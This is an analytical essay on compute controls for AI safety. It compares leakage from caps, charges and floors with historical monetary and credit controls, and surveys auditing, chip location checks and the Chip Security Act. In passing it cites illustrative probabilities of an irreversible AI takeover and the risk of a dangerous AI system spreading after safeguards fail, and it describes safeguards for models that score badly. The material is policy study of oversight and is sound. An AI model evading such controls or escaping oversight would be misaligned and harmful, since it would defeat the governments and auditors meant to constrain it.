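This is one reason Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. Controls that depend on voluntary agreement will tend to cover developers who care about safety and miss those who don't, although the regulated companies aren't always the more careful ones.

Risk per unit of compute also depends on how advanced a developer is. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in models trained by the developers who invest the most in compute. A careless start-up two years behind the frontier may therefore be less dangerous than a careful leader. If so, moving compute from the leader to the start-up would reduce risk until the start-up caught up.

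The lead is also useful for defence. After a leading developer finds a dangerous capability, it can warn the government and use its model to find and repair weaknesses before others can reproduce the capability. Pilz and colleagues think society's ability to limit the harm depends on the length of this interval. If restraint shortened it from six months to one month, defenders would lose five months of preparation, even though total compute had fallen and nobody had become less careful. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China partly to gain time for managing risks.

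Having less compute can also raise risk inside a restrained company. The AI Futures Project gives the example of safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute. Under a compute cap, a company that adopted them would get a tenth as much done. A limit on risk would instead give all the companies a reason to adopt them together.

How much leakage should worry us depends heavily on how dangerous unrestrained development would be. For the sake of example, the AI Futures Project supposes that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good US regulation could reduce this to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. If the risk of outside developers causing such a takeover is independent and was negligible before the policy, leakage would have to raise that risk to 58% before the policy did more harm than good. If the policy instead cut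 the risk from 5% to 3%, an added risk of about 2% from outsiders would cancel the benefit. People who expect a race to end in disaster can therefore accept much more leakage than people who think the danger is small, who have good reason to object to even a moderate amount.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports trying hard to gain the ability to restrain AI and argues that even limited or temporary success could matter a lot. But it accepts that trade-offs like these could count against the particular kinds of restraint available.

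Temporary restraint can also do lasting harm. A start-up that buys chips during a two-year cap will still have them when the cap ends, and by then it will have trained staff and found customers. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists the spread of hardware among developments that could make later control difficult or impossible. An early cap with gaps could spread chips among more owners and so weaken a stricter cap that a government needed later.

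## What monetary and credit controls show about uneven reach

Financial regulators faced leakage long before anyone tried to control compute. When a rule makes some banks lend less, borrowers look for money elsewhere. Banks file detailed accounts every quarter, so economists can measure which banks cut their lending and how much of that business moved to other lenders, but nobody has comparable records for compute.

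The table pairs four financial instruments with the compute controls they most resemble.

| Financial instrument | How it works | Nearest compute control |
|---|---|---|
| Policy interest rate | The central bank sets the price of overnight money | A charge on each unit of compute |
| Reserve requirement | A bank must set aside a share of its deposits | A floor on external inference or safety research |
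| Credit ceiling | A bank may not lend, or grow, beyond a limit | A cap on R&D compute |
| Capital requirement | A bank must use more shareholders' money to fund riskier lending | Safeguards that grow with a model's capability |

People in AI policy have borrowed from finance before. Egan and Heim based their KYC scheme on the duties of banks. In an informal podcast interview with Aaron, the researcher Nathan Barnard drew on stress tests, in which central banks check whether banks could survive a severe downturn. He suggested that AI regulators could be independent and staffed with technical experts, as central banks are. He also suggested that compute could give governments power over leading developers similar to central banks' power over lending, but accepted that this might not work if AI systems improved themselves very quickly. A 2026 proposal based on capital requirements, described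 below, is much more detailed.

### The policy interest rate and a charge on compute

When a central bank raises its policy rate, the rate it sets for very short-term money, borrowing becomes more expensive across the economy, even from lenders that no bank regulator supervises. A charge on compute would also work through price. In the earlier example, a fee of $10 million per thousand chips led a developer to cut the number of chips it used for R&D from 400,000 to 300,000.

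That developer could afford as much compute as it wanted. A start-up with $200 million a year to spend might have more good experiments than it can pay for. At $20 million per thousand chips, it rents 10,000 chips. When the fee raises the price to $30 million, it can afford only 6,667. The start-up loses a third of its research compute, compared with a quarter for the large developer, even though each of its chips may be worth far more to it than the new price.

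#### Small banks with little cash

Similarly, when the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tightens policy, banks lose some of their insured deposits. A bank could replace them by selling large uninsured certificates of deposit, but small banks struggle to find buyers, who would lose money if the bank failed. NBER's *Monetary Policy Affects Illiquid Banks More than Others* (1997) explains that a small bank may cut its loans instead. A bank with plenty of cash and securities has slack it can use before cutting loans.

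Stein and Kashyap (2000), in *What Do a Million Observations on Banks Say*, used quarterly data on every insured commercial bank in the US from 1976 to 1993. They found that when the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy, a bank's lending depended more on its stock of liquid assets, almost entirely among the smallest 95% of banks. Comparing banks of similar size helps to separate the supply of loans from demand, because higher rates should discourage the customers of cash-rich and cash-poor banks about equally. They warn that their results don't show precisely how much this effect matters for total lending.

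#### Large banks with foreign offices

Size was only part of the explanation. *Banking Globalization and Monetary Transmission* (Cetorelli and Goldberg, 2012) repeated the test on data from 1980 to 2005, dividing the largest 5% of banks into those with and without foreign offices. Tighter policy made lending depend more on liquid assets at the large domestic banks, but not at the global ones. For the median large domestic bank, a rise of one percentage point in the Federal Reserve's rate cut loan growth by 0.13 percentage points each quarter. The global banks were bigger on average, but the pattern was the same without the largest 1% of banks. Small banks were also protected if they belonged to the same group as a global bank, but not if the large bank in their group was purely domestic.

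American banks have to report how much their head offices owe their foreign offices, which allowed Cetorelli and Goldberg to follow the money. After a one-point rise in the rate, the median global bank took in an extra $74.3 million from its foreign offices over a year. To judge whether this was enough, they worked out how much lending a global bank would have lost if it had reacted like a domestic one. They took their largest estimate for domestic banks, 0.25 percentage points a quarter, and applied it to the average global bank's $8.3 billion of loans:

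8.3 billion × 0.0025 × 4 = $83 million.

The foreign money would cover about nine-tenths of that. This comparison is rough because it sets a median bank's inflow against an average bank's loans. With the estimate of 0.13 points, the lost lending would be only about $43 million. Under either estimate, the foreign offices supplied enough to replace most or all of the lost lending.

The foreign offices then had less to lend to their own customers, so part of the tightening took effect abroad. Cetorelli and Goldberg conclude that studies of domestic lending alone underestimate the effect of monetary policy.

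Developer C, which kept its research going on foreign chips, did roughly what these banks do. When a global bank brings money home, its foreign customers get less credit, so total lending still falls. But a developer that moves foreign chips from serving customers to research restores its total R&D compute, so the control achieves less.

### Do higher interest rates slow AI investment?

In autumn 2026, investors and economists argued about whether higher interest rates would affect AI companies. The hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman suggested that they might not, because winning the race to superintelligence has a "near infinite ROI" (return on investment). John Arnold, co-chair of the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, argued that higher rates could even make inflation worse. He thought they would not change demand for chips and power but would raise costs for other companies, which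 would pass some of them on to consumers.

In a newsletter carried by Mint, the Wall Street Journal's chief economics commentator replied that both men were looking only at what AI companies pay to borrow. Higher rates also make investors less willing to take risks, so companies find it harder to sell shares, issue risky bonds or borrow from private funds. He recalled that internet entrepreneurs dismissed the Federal Reserve's rate rises in 2000, shortly before the dot-com bubble burst.

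Ackman and Arnold seem to be right about the direct cost to the richest companies. *How The AI Boom Is Challenging Central Banking* (2026), an article by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the five largest American cloud companies issued $222 billion of debt between January and 22 September. An extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost them $2.2 billion a year, about 0.3% of the $764 billion that Goldman Sachs projected the major American technology companies would invest in 2026.

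The commentator's argument applies better to developers that depend on outside investors. A company with plenty of cash or fixed-rate loans can wait out high rates, but one that has to refinance soon or raise new money can't. Steptoe points out that independent developers short of capital may turn to cloud providers, which often require a developer they fund to spend much of the money on the provider's cloud services. Higher rates could therefore slow some developers and make them more dependent on the companies that own the chips.

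Companies that don't respond to higher rates also shift the burden to others. If AI spending keeps pushing up inflation, the Federal Reserve may have to raise rates until households and other businesses cut back enough to offset it. A government that kept raising a compute charge until total R&D fell by a target amount would have a similar problem. Much of the reduction would come from developers with tight budgets, while the richest might hardly change their plans.

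So far this argument is theoretical, and the sources on both sides are commentary. Researchers could test it with a comparison like Stein and Kashyap's, measuring how much compute cash-rich and cash-poor developers buy after a rate rise. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the result would be far less precise than Stein and Kashyap's, which was based on a million observations of banks.

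### Reserve requirements and compute floors

A reserve requirement makes a bank keep a fraction of its deposits as cash or in an account at the central bank. Similarly, a floor on inference or safety research makes a developer reserve a fraction of its compute for that use. Under either rule, a firm that grows can do more of everything.

If reserves earn no interest, the requirement works like a tax. With a reserve ratio *r* and a market interest rate *i*, the bank gives up *ri* a year on each dollar of deposits. At a fixed ratio of 10%, this cost rises from 0.5 cents to 1.2 cents when the market rate rises from 5% to 12%.

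A floor on published safety research would work in much the same way. The developer earns little from the compute it sets aside, and gives up more as capabilities research becomes more valuable. A floor on external inference costs the developer less because customers pay for the compute. The developer loses only the difference between what the research would have been worth and what customers pay.

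#### Banks that left the Federal Reserve

Before 1980, the Federal Reserve could set reserve requirements only for its member banks. Federally chartered banks had to be members, but they could leave by switching to a state charter. State-chartered banks could choose whether to join. The Federal Reserve paid no interest on reserves, while many states let nonmember banks count interest-paying securities, or balances they already kept at other banks, towards their reserves.

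As interest rates climbed in the 1970s, membership in the Federal Reserve became more expensive, and many banks left. A bank could leave by changing its legal status and go on lending in the same town, with the same offices, staff and customers. The banks that stayed faced a heavier tax than their competitors, and the Federal Reserve's requirements covered a shrinking share of the country's deposits.

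Congress responded with the Monetary Control Act of 1980, which extended reserve requirements to all depository institutions, including non-member banks, savings and loan associations, credit unions and the American branches of foreign banks. Banks could no longer save money on reserves by leaving the Federal Reserve. The Act also reduced the burden on existing members, gave non-members about eight years to reach their full requirements, and let every covered institution borrow from the Federal Reserve and buy its services, such as cheque clearing.

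The Act still left out some competitors, such as money market funds. People could withdraw savings from these funds easily, much like deposits, but the funds weren't depository institutions, so they didn't have to hold reserves. A compute floor that covered "frontier developers" could likewise miss a data company or a cloud provider that did research on a developer's behalf.

Rules that exempt small firms create another gap. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators introduced the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires large banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Sarkar, Shachar and Roberts, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Harvard, find that lending moved to smaller banks outside the rule, and that the risk of banks having to sell assets at distressed prices did not fall across the banking sector. Exempting start-ups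 from a compute floor would spare them the harsh effects described earlier, but research might move to them as lending moved to the smaller banks.

### Credit ceilings, Britain's corset and caps on R&D

A credit ceiling limits how much each bank may lend. Britain used such ceilings until 1971, when it dropped them to encourage competition. In 1973 bank lending to the private sector grew by 33%. Banks funded the loans by paying whatever rate was necessary to attract large deposits in the wholesale money markets, so their lending grew about as fast as customers wanted to borrow.

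In December 1973 the Bank of England introduced a control known as the corset. According to the Bank's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), the corset limited the growth of each bank's interest-bearing sterling deposits. A bank that went over its limit had to hand part of the excess to the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. The share rose in steps from 5% to 50%.

These steps could be very expensive. A bank that must hand over a share *d* of each extra pound it raises can lend only 1 − *d* of that pound. If the market interest rate is *i*, each pound it lends costs it *i* / (1 − *d*). The table uses the steps that applied from November 1974 and an illustrative market rate of 12%.

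| Growth above the limit | Share handed over | Cost of funding another pound of loans |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 0 | 12% |
| Up to 3% | 5% | 12.6% |
| 3% to 5% | 25% | 16% |
| More than 5% | 50% | 24% |

The Bank of England preferred penalties to absolute ceilings because they gave banks more flexibility. It had also considered limiting the interest that banks could pay depositors, but rejected this partly because such limits tend to have no effect until market rates pass them, then suddenly drive money out of the banks, as happened in the US in 1966. A fixed cap on R&D compute could start to bind just as abruptly, whereas a stepped charge would let a developer go slightly over the limit at a small cost.

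#### Whom the corset squeezed

The Bank of England first kept the corset in place until February 1975, then brought it back in November 1976 for about nine months and in June 1978 for two years. The first time, banks could grow by 8% over the first six months, compared with only 3% the second time. The Bank exempted the smallest banks, those with less than £3 million of the relevant deposits at first and less than £10 million by 1978.

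The corset based each bank's limit on its own recent size, so a bank that wasn't growing paid nothing, while one that was winning customers from its rivals could pay heavily. The Bank of England acknowledged that the corset held back changes in market share, but accepted this because it meant to use the corset only for short periods, with competition resuming in between.

The same design would be severe for fast-growing AI developers. A developer quadrupling its R&D compute every year would use up a six-month growth allowance of 8% in about three weeks. A developer that had stopped expanding would have no difficulty, and a new company would have no past use on which to base a limit.

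Limits based on past size also give firms a reason to grow before the limits take effect. In February 1978 a Treasury minister, Denzil Davies, told Parliament that the government could bring the corset back without notice and measure growth from a date before the announcement (Hansard (1978)). The Bank of England did both that June, using average deposits from November to April as the starting point. This prevented a last-minute rush. But a bank that expected the corset to return had good reason to always keep its deposits high, and a developer expecting a cap based on past R&D would have the same reason to use more compute now.

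#### Bills and foreign banks

Banks soon found ways to arrange loans that didn't appear in their deposits. A company that needed money could issue a bill, a promise to pay a fixed sum on a certain date. A bank would guarantee the bill for a fee, and the company would sell it to an investor who might otherwise have put the money in the bank. The investor got a safe short-term asset, and the company got its money without creating a deposit that counted towards the bank's limit. People called this the "bill leak".

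For most of the time the corset was in force, exchange controls made it hard for British residents to do the same thing through foreign banks. The government relaxed those controls in June 1979 and abolished them in October, after which residents could deposit sterling with banks abroad and borrow it back. The Bank of England's account describes large-scale diversion offshore as a possibility but does not measure how much took place. The possibility was enough to undermine the corset, and in March 1980 the authorities announced that it would end. Broad measures of the money supply jumped that summer as business returned to the banks' books.

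The exchange controls had helped make the corset effective, although they had a different purpose. Chip export controls could likewise limit leakage from an American pacing rule to China, so a government that relaxed those controls for commercial reasons might unintentionally weaken the pacing rule.

The Bank of England judged that the scheme had largely contained wholesale deposits, which were what it measured. But some of the borrowing the scheme was meant to restrain had moved elsewhere. Similarly, a regulator that capped R&D compute could see its figures improve while developers bought training data from outside firms.

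### Capital requirements and safeguards that grow with capability

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Suppose a bank with £10 million of capital is right at a 10% minimum, and the minimum rises to 11%. If the bank can't raise more capital, it has to cut its risk-weighted assets from £100 million to about £91 million.

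Basel III, the international standards that regulators agreed on after the 2008 crisis, adds a buffer that each country can raise in a credit boom and lower in a recession. Regulators call such tools macro-prudential because they protect the whole financial system as well as individual banks.

#### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of Basel III to AI systems that developers use internally. Mehta chose internal systems because they are often more capable than released ones and fewer laws cover them. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments.

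The first of his three measures, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model *m* could do:

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*).

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen so far. *R* is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁵. Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models, because otherwise a powerful model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero.

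His second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Under his provisional weights, 100 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 100, while 100 hours by an equally independent tester who can only send the model questions count as 20. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

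A developer whose model scored badly would have to isolate it from networks, restrict its tools, deploy it more slowly or commission more audits. Requirements would tighten when capabilities were rising quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed. The largest developers would face the strictest rules. A developer that could afford the safeguards could continue at full speed, because this arrangement, unlike a cap, doesn't limit R&D compute directly.

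Because autonomy and reach are measured against the current leaders, *A* would stay the same for every developer if all their systems became twice as autonomous in a year. Total ECAR would therefore miss the increase. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate, but his index of industry-wide progress would have to rely mostly on its other components, such as capability tests and benchmark trends, to detect the increase.

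Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness of his scheme. Banks allowed to estimate their own risks have chosen assumptions that lower their capital requirements. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own estimates must still count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta suggests a similar backstop for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the difference.

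#### How much of the effect leaked in Britain

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) provides one of the most direct measurements of leakage. Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated. The ratios ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%. The study uses 132 changes in these ratios.

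The FSA regulated 104 of the banks in the study, including British subsidiaries of foreign banks. It did not set capital requirements for another 173, which were British branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, while a branch is part of its foreign parent and answers to the parent's home regulator. A branch and a subsidiary could be on the same street and lend to the same customers.

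To estimate the effect of a higher requirement, the study had to rule out that the FSA was reacting to a bank's lending. It cites evidence that the FSA's decisions depended mostly on how a bank organised its systems and reporting. It also accounts for changes in loan demand, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

Regulated banks lent less when their requirements rose. The unregulated branches lent more when requirements rose for a comparable group of regulated banks, which offset part of the initial effect, a leakage rate of about a third. The estimate covers only branches inside Britain, so it leaves out any borrowing that companies moved to bonds or to lenders abroad. Aiyar and colleagues argue that these are poorer substitutes for most borrowers, because a lender needs local knowledge to judge and monitor a loan.

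There is little reason to expect the same figure for compute. An unregulated bank has to learn about a borrower before it can replace a regulated lender, but a chip that one developer gives up can be used by another immediately. Leakage from a limit on buying chips could therefore be well above a third, especially while supply is fixed. An external-inference floor doesn't free any chips for other developers, so its leakage rate could be much lower.

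The study also shows that a cap can bind a developer that stays below it. Most banks keep more capital than the minimum so that an unexpected loss doesn't put them in breach. In the study, a requirement binds if a bank changes its behaviour when the minimum changes. A developer with a cap of 300,000 chips might plan to use only 285,000, in case a project ran over. The other 15,000 would look like slack to an outsider, but the developer would use more chips if the cap rose.

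Bank stress tests are a more encouraging example for regulators. Barnard told Aaron that banks do seem to move business to countries with lighter rules, but that the major central banks still adopted demanding tests after 2008. He found little sign that fear of losing business abroad had held them back. When business moves abroad, a rule becomes less effective, but governments don't always respond by weakening their rules to compete.

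### Where the analogy fails

#### No authority issues compute

The Federal Reserve can create as much bank money as it likes at almost no cost, which is how it keeps its interest rate on target. A government can't create chips this way. It can set a charge on compute, but how much of that charge developers end up paying depends on the market.

Suppose the charge is *t* per chip and every buyer pays it. If a 1% rise in price reduces demand by *e*% and increases supply by *s*%, the price that buyers pay, including the charge, rises by about

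*t* × *s* / (*e* + *s*).

With *e* = 1 and a charge of $10 million per thousand chips, buyers pay $6.7 million more per thousand if *s* is 2, and $3.3 million more if *s* is 0.5. If supply is completely fixed, they pay nothing more, because sellers have to cut their price by the full charge to sell all their chips. Developers then use as much compute as before. The earlier example, in which the fee cut a developer's R&D by a quarter, held the market price constant. That assumption is reasonable for a charge on one developer but not for a charge on the whole industry.

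A charge on R&D alone would avoid this problem, because developers could move existing chips from research to serving customers even if nobody could make more. But the government would have to tell the two uses apart, as it would under a floor.

Compute controls are also harder to loosen than monetary policy. A central bank that cuts its rate can supply the extra money at once, but a government that removed a compute control during a shortage would only let developers compete for the existing chips. In a financial crisis, central banks can also lend banks enough to stop a panic. Mehta notes that nothing comparable would be available if a dangerous AI system spread after the safeguards had failed.

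#### Chips are slow to build and move

A global bank can move money back to its home country in seconds, while a new data centre takes months or years to build. Leakage into new capacity should therefore be much slower than leakage in banking. The first corset lasted 14 months, and Anthropic orders its capacity about that far ahead, so a compute control of the same length might end before much new capacity had opened outside it.

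A short control would favour developers that already have chips elsewhere even more than a long one would, because their competitors would have no time to build capacity there.

#### Compute isn't interchangeable

Chips are less interchangeable than money. A dollar from a bank's London office is as useful in New York as any other dollar, but two chips with the same peak speed can differ greatly in memory, networking and software. These differences limit leakage, because a chip that one developer gives up may not suit another's research. They also make leakage harder to measure, since a regulator has to decide how much each kind of chip counts. Counting chips by peak speed alone would overstate how much research those with weaker memory, networking or software could replace.

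Safeguards based on capability are even harder to audit. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an inspector can compare what it owns with what it owes. Mehta points out that capability has no such accounting identity, and that no market continually reprices a developer's risk as lenders and investors reprice a bank's. AI capabilities also change over weeks or months, while credit cycles take years, so supervisors would have much less time to correct a mistake.

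#### One unrestrained developer may be enough

Central banks mostly care about total lending. If a control cuts lending by £3 billion and other lenders replace £1 billion, lending still falls by £2 billion, which slows the economy. A government worried about the first dangerous AI system may care more about the most advanced developer than about the total compute that all developers use.

Suppose ten equally advanced developers each use 100 units of R&D compute, and a control halves the amount that nine of them use. The total falls from 1,000 to 550, which would be a great success if the aim were to reduce total compute. But the tenth developer still has 100 units and may reach a dangerous capability at about the same time as before. Others might then distil or steal its model, whereas one bank's loan doesn't enable every other bank to make the same loan.

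Bank regulators sometimes face a similar problem, because the failure of one very large bank can bring down others. They impose stricter rules on such banks, and Mehta proposes the same for the most important AI developers. But stricter rules wouldn't help if the tenth developer were outside the regulated perimeter, because it could still reach the dangerous capability first, even if the leakage rate were zero.

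## Designs that widen coverage, and what they cost

A government that wants a compute control to bind more evenly can extend it to more developers, or to more of each developer's compute. The table lists the main designs, some of which work only if other countries take part.

| Design | Gap it closes | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating the developer as a company | Rules on cloud providers miss owners of chips, and rules on models miss small but capable ones | One country |
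| Consolidated counting | Developers split compute between subsidiaries, providers and countries | One country, for its own developers |
| Auditors inside companies | Outsiders can't see what the chips are doing | One country, for sites on its territory |
| Location checks | Smugglers move exported chips to forbidden buyers | The country whose export law covers the chips |
| Conditional chip supply | A developer or a country refuses oversight | One country at home, the main chip-producing countries abroad |
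| Reciprocal limits | A developer moves to a country with looser limits | Every country where a developer could get a lot of compute |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach legal duties to the developer rather than to its cloud provider or a particular model. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company couldn't escape these duties by buying its own chips. Similarly, after the Monetary Control Act, American banks could no longer escape reserve requirements by leaving the Federal Reserve.

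A company threshold also works better for small models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A spending threshold would cover OpenAI whatever the size of its next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, because a developer could stay unregulated by not looking for them. That objection is weaker against Amodei's capability thresholds if the agency does the testing and the law already covers the company.

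A developer might try to split its spending across several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this before. American labour law can treat closely linked firms as a single employer, banking regulators look for common control, and courts sometimes disregard a shell company's separate identity. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such attempt to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

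A spending threshold still favours Google, which pays less for each unit of compute than a company that rents it. The law could cover any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a training-compute threshold, a combination that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider possible.

People often object that wide coverage burdens small firms and protects large ones from competition. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, before paying for certification. That sum would matter to a start-up with five employees but hardly to a company above the $1 billion threshold. A high threshold answers most of this objection because it exempts small firms.

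The same threshold limits the law to the largest developers, so if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, the law would miss many of the companies that could build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close cooperation between countries. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

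### Counting the whole group's compute

Consolidated counting adds up all the compute a corporate group owns or rents, in every country. It would have removed developer C's advantage from its foreign chips in the earlier example, and it would stop a developer from dividing its research between cloud providers to stay under a cap on each.

The law has to specify which chips count toward a developer's total. Suppose a developer owns 40% of a foreign venture that has 100,000 chips, and uses 80,000 of them. If the law counted only majority-owned ventures, the total would include none of these chips. If it counted chips in proportion to ownership, the total would include 40,000. Only a test based on use would include all 80,000, the number that matters for the developer's research.

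The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is a partial example, because whether it covers a subsidiary depends on the parent company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre operators to start by reviewing who owns or controls their customers. Morrison Foerster adds that a supplier can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product, however small a share of the product the chips make up.

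But the rule doesn't add up compute across unlinked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. If the limit applied to each developer's worldwide total, dividing compute between sites wouldn't reduce the amount counted. BIS would struggle to enforce such a limit against a Chinese developer, which has no duty to report its total to the US government. Congress could require American developers to report theirs.

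Checking those reports abroad is harder, because an American inspector can't enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the Emirates' consent. A regulator could compare the developer's figures with its invoices and contracts, which would probably expose a large omission. Consolidated counting also doesn't cover companies outside the group, such as a start-up that buys the chips a restrained developer gives up.

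### Auditors inside companies

A developer's total compute does not show what the developer uses it for. The AI Futures Project would enforce its compute floors with auditors who have about as much access as a trusted employee. METR has had roughly this kind of access at Anthropic. Weaker versions would let auditors ask the company a fixed list of questions, while stronger ones would let them measure how it divides its compute, for example with devices attached to the data centre's network.

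The auditors would check the external inference a company reports and whether the company follows the rules on training data described earlier. They can do this whether the company owns or rents its chips, which closes the gap left by a rule on cloud providers.

The auditors could come from independent firms that the government certifies, as it does the bodies that accredit American colleges. They could also work for a government agency, though the agency might need a new law from Congress to insist on entry. In either case, the AI Futures Project recommends vetting them and negotiating their access in advance. Auditors can't see work that a developer hides at an undeclared site, and they have no access to companies the law doesn't cover.

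Companies have good reason to worry about what auditors would learn. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. An AI auditor might see a developer's algorithms and its customers' conversations.

Some checks reveal much less. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Visiting inspectors could check just a few randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring.

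A check like this could help enforce a suspension, when most chips should be idle. It wouldn't be enough for an inference floor, because a chip is equally busy whether it is answering a customer or running an experiment. The AI Futures Project suggests two tools that might help. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it ran, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The group also points out that an AI system could do some of the auditing and have its memory wiped afterwards. Both the company and the regulator would have to trust that system.

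The more finely a control distinguishes between uses of compute, the more its auditors need to see. A cap on total chips would intrude least, and a required minimum of safety research, with no duty to publish it, would intrude most.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A consolidated total is also wrong if chips have gone to places that nobody reports. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced chips sent abroad have a way to detect diversion to countries such as China.

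One such mechanism measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key that only that chip holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Someone who extracted the key could still fake the response from another machine near the server.

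The act would also allow methods simpler than location signals, such as inspections and statements from companies (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026).

#### Where the act stands

Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also require chip manufacturers to share credible information about diversion. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress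 still had to pass.

The checks may not become compulsory for years. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes the committee's March text, which gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department would have up to four years from enactment to require better ones, and could decide not to. If the act became law in December 2026 on those terms, the basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the better ones until the end of 2030. The final deadlines could differ, though Eastland's sources say the text changed little.

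Rehman also objects that the act allows "periodic" inspections and doesn't require surprise ones, which would give operators less time to hide anything. Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If an operator had diverted 1% of its chips, an inspector who looked for 300 chips chosen at random from the delivery records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

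If 10% were missing, about 30 chips would be enough.

#### Whether the checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America.

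Nvidia itself has since weakened the objection. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of what Nvidia sells in a year. The tool shows that tracking works for customers who cooperate, but a smuggler would keep the chip off the internet. The regulator would then learn that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

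Location checks don't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese developer rented it. The act also covers only exported chips, so it would do little to support a domestic pacing rule. But it could help with American developers' foreign sites, because the committee's text lets the Commerce Department keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman would make that register compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

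### Making chip supply depend on oversight

Belfield, who co-wrote the earlier paper by Sastry and colleagues, suggests using access to chips as a reward for accepting oversight. A government would let a developer accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training only if the developer submitted to regulation. Internationally, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would certify each country's rules, and members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries without a certificate. This follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that haven't accepted IAEA safeguards.

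The agreement would close the gap that Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. He proposes to build it in stages:

- Manufacturers and large buyers would record every transfer of an advanced chip in a register. Six companies could start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Inspectors would check the register at random, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip.
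- New chips would carry security features such as location checks.
- Members would withhold chips from countries that refused to join.

The agreement needs few founding members, because the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in making advanced chips. Refusing to sell would also be a strong threat, because a developer that stopped receiving chips would soon fall behind its rivals. But the developer could keep using the chips it had, so the threat would be weak against one already close to a dangerous capability.

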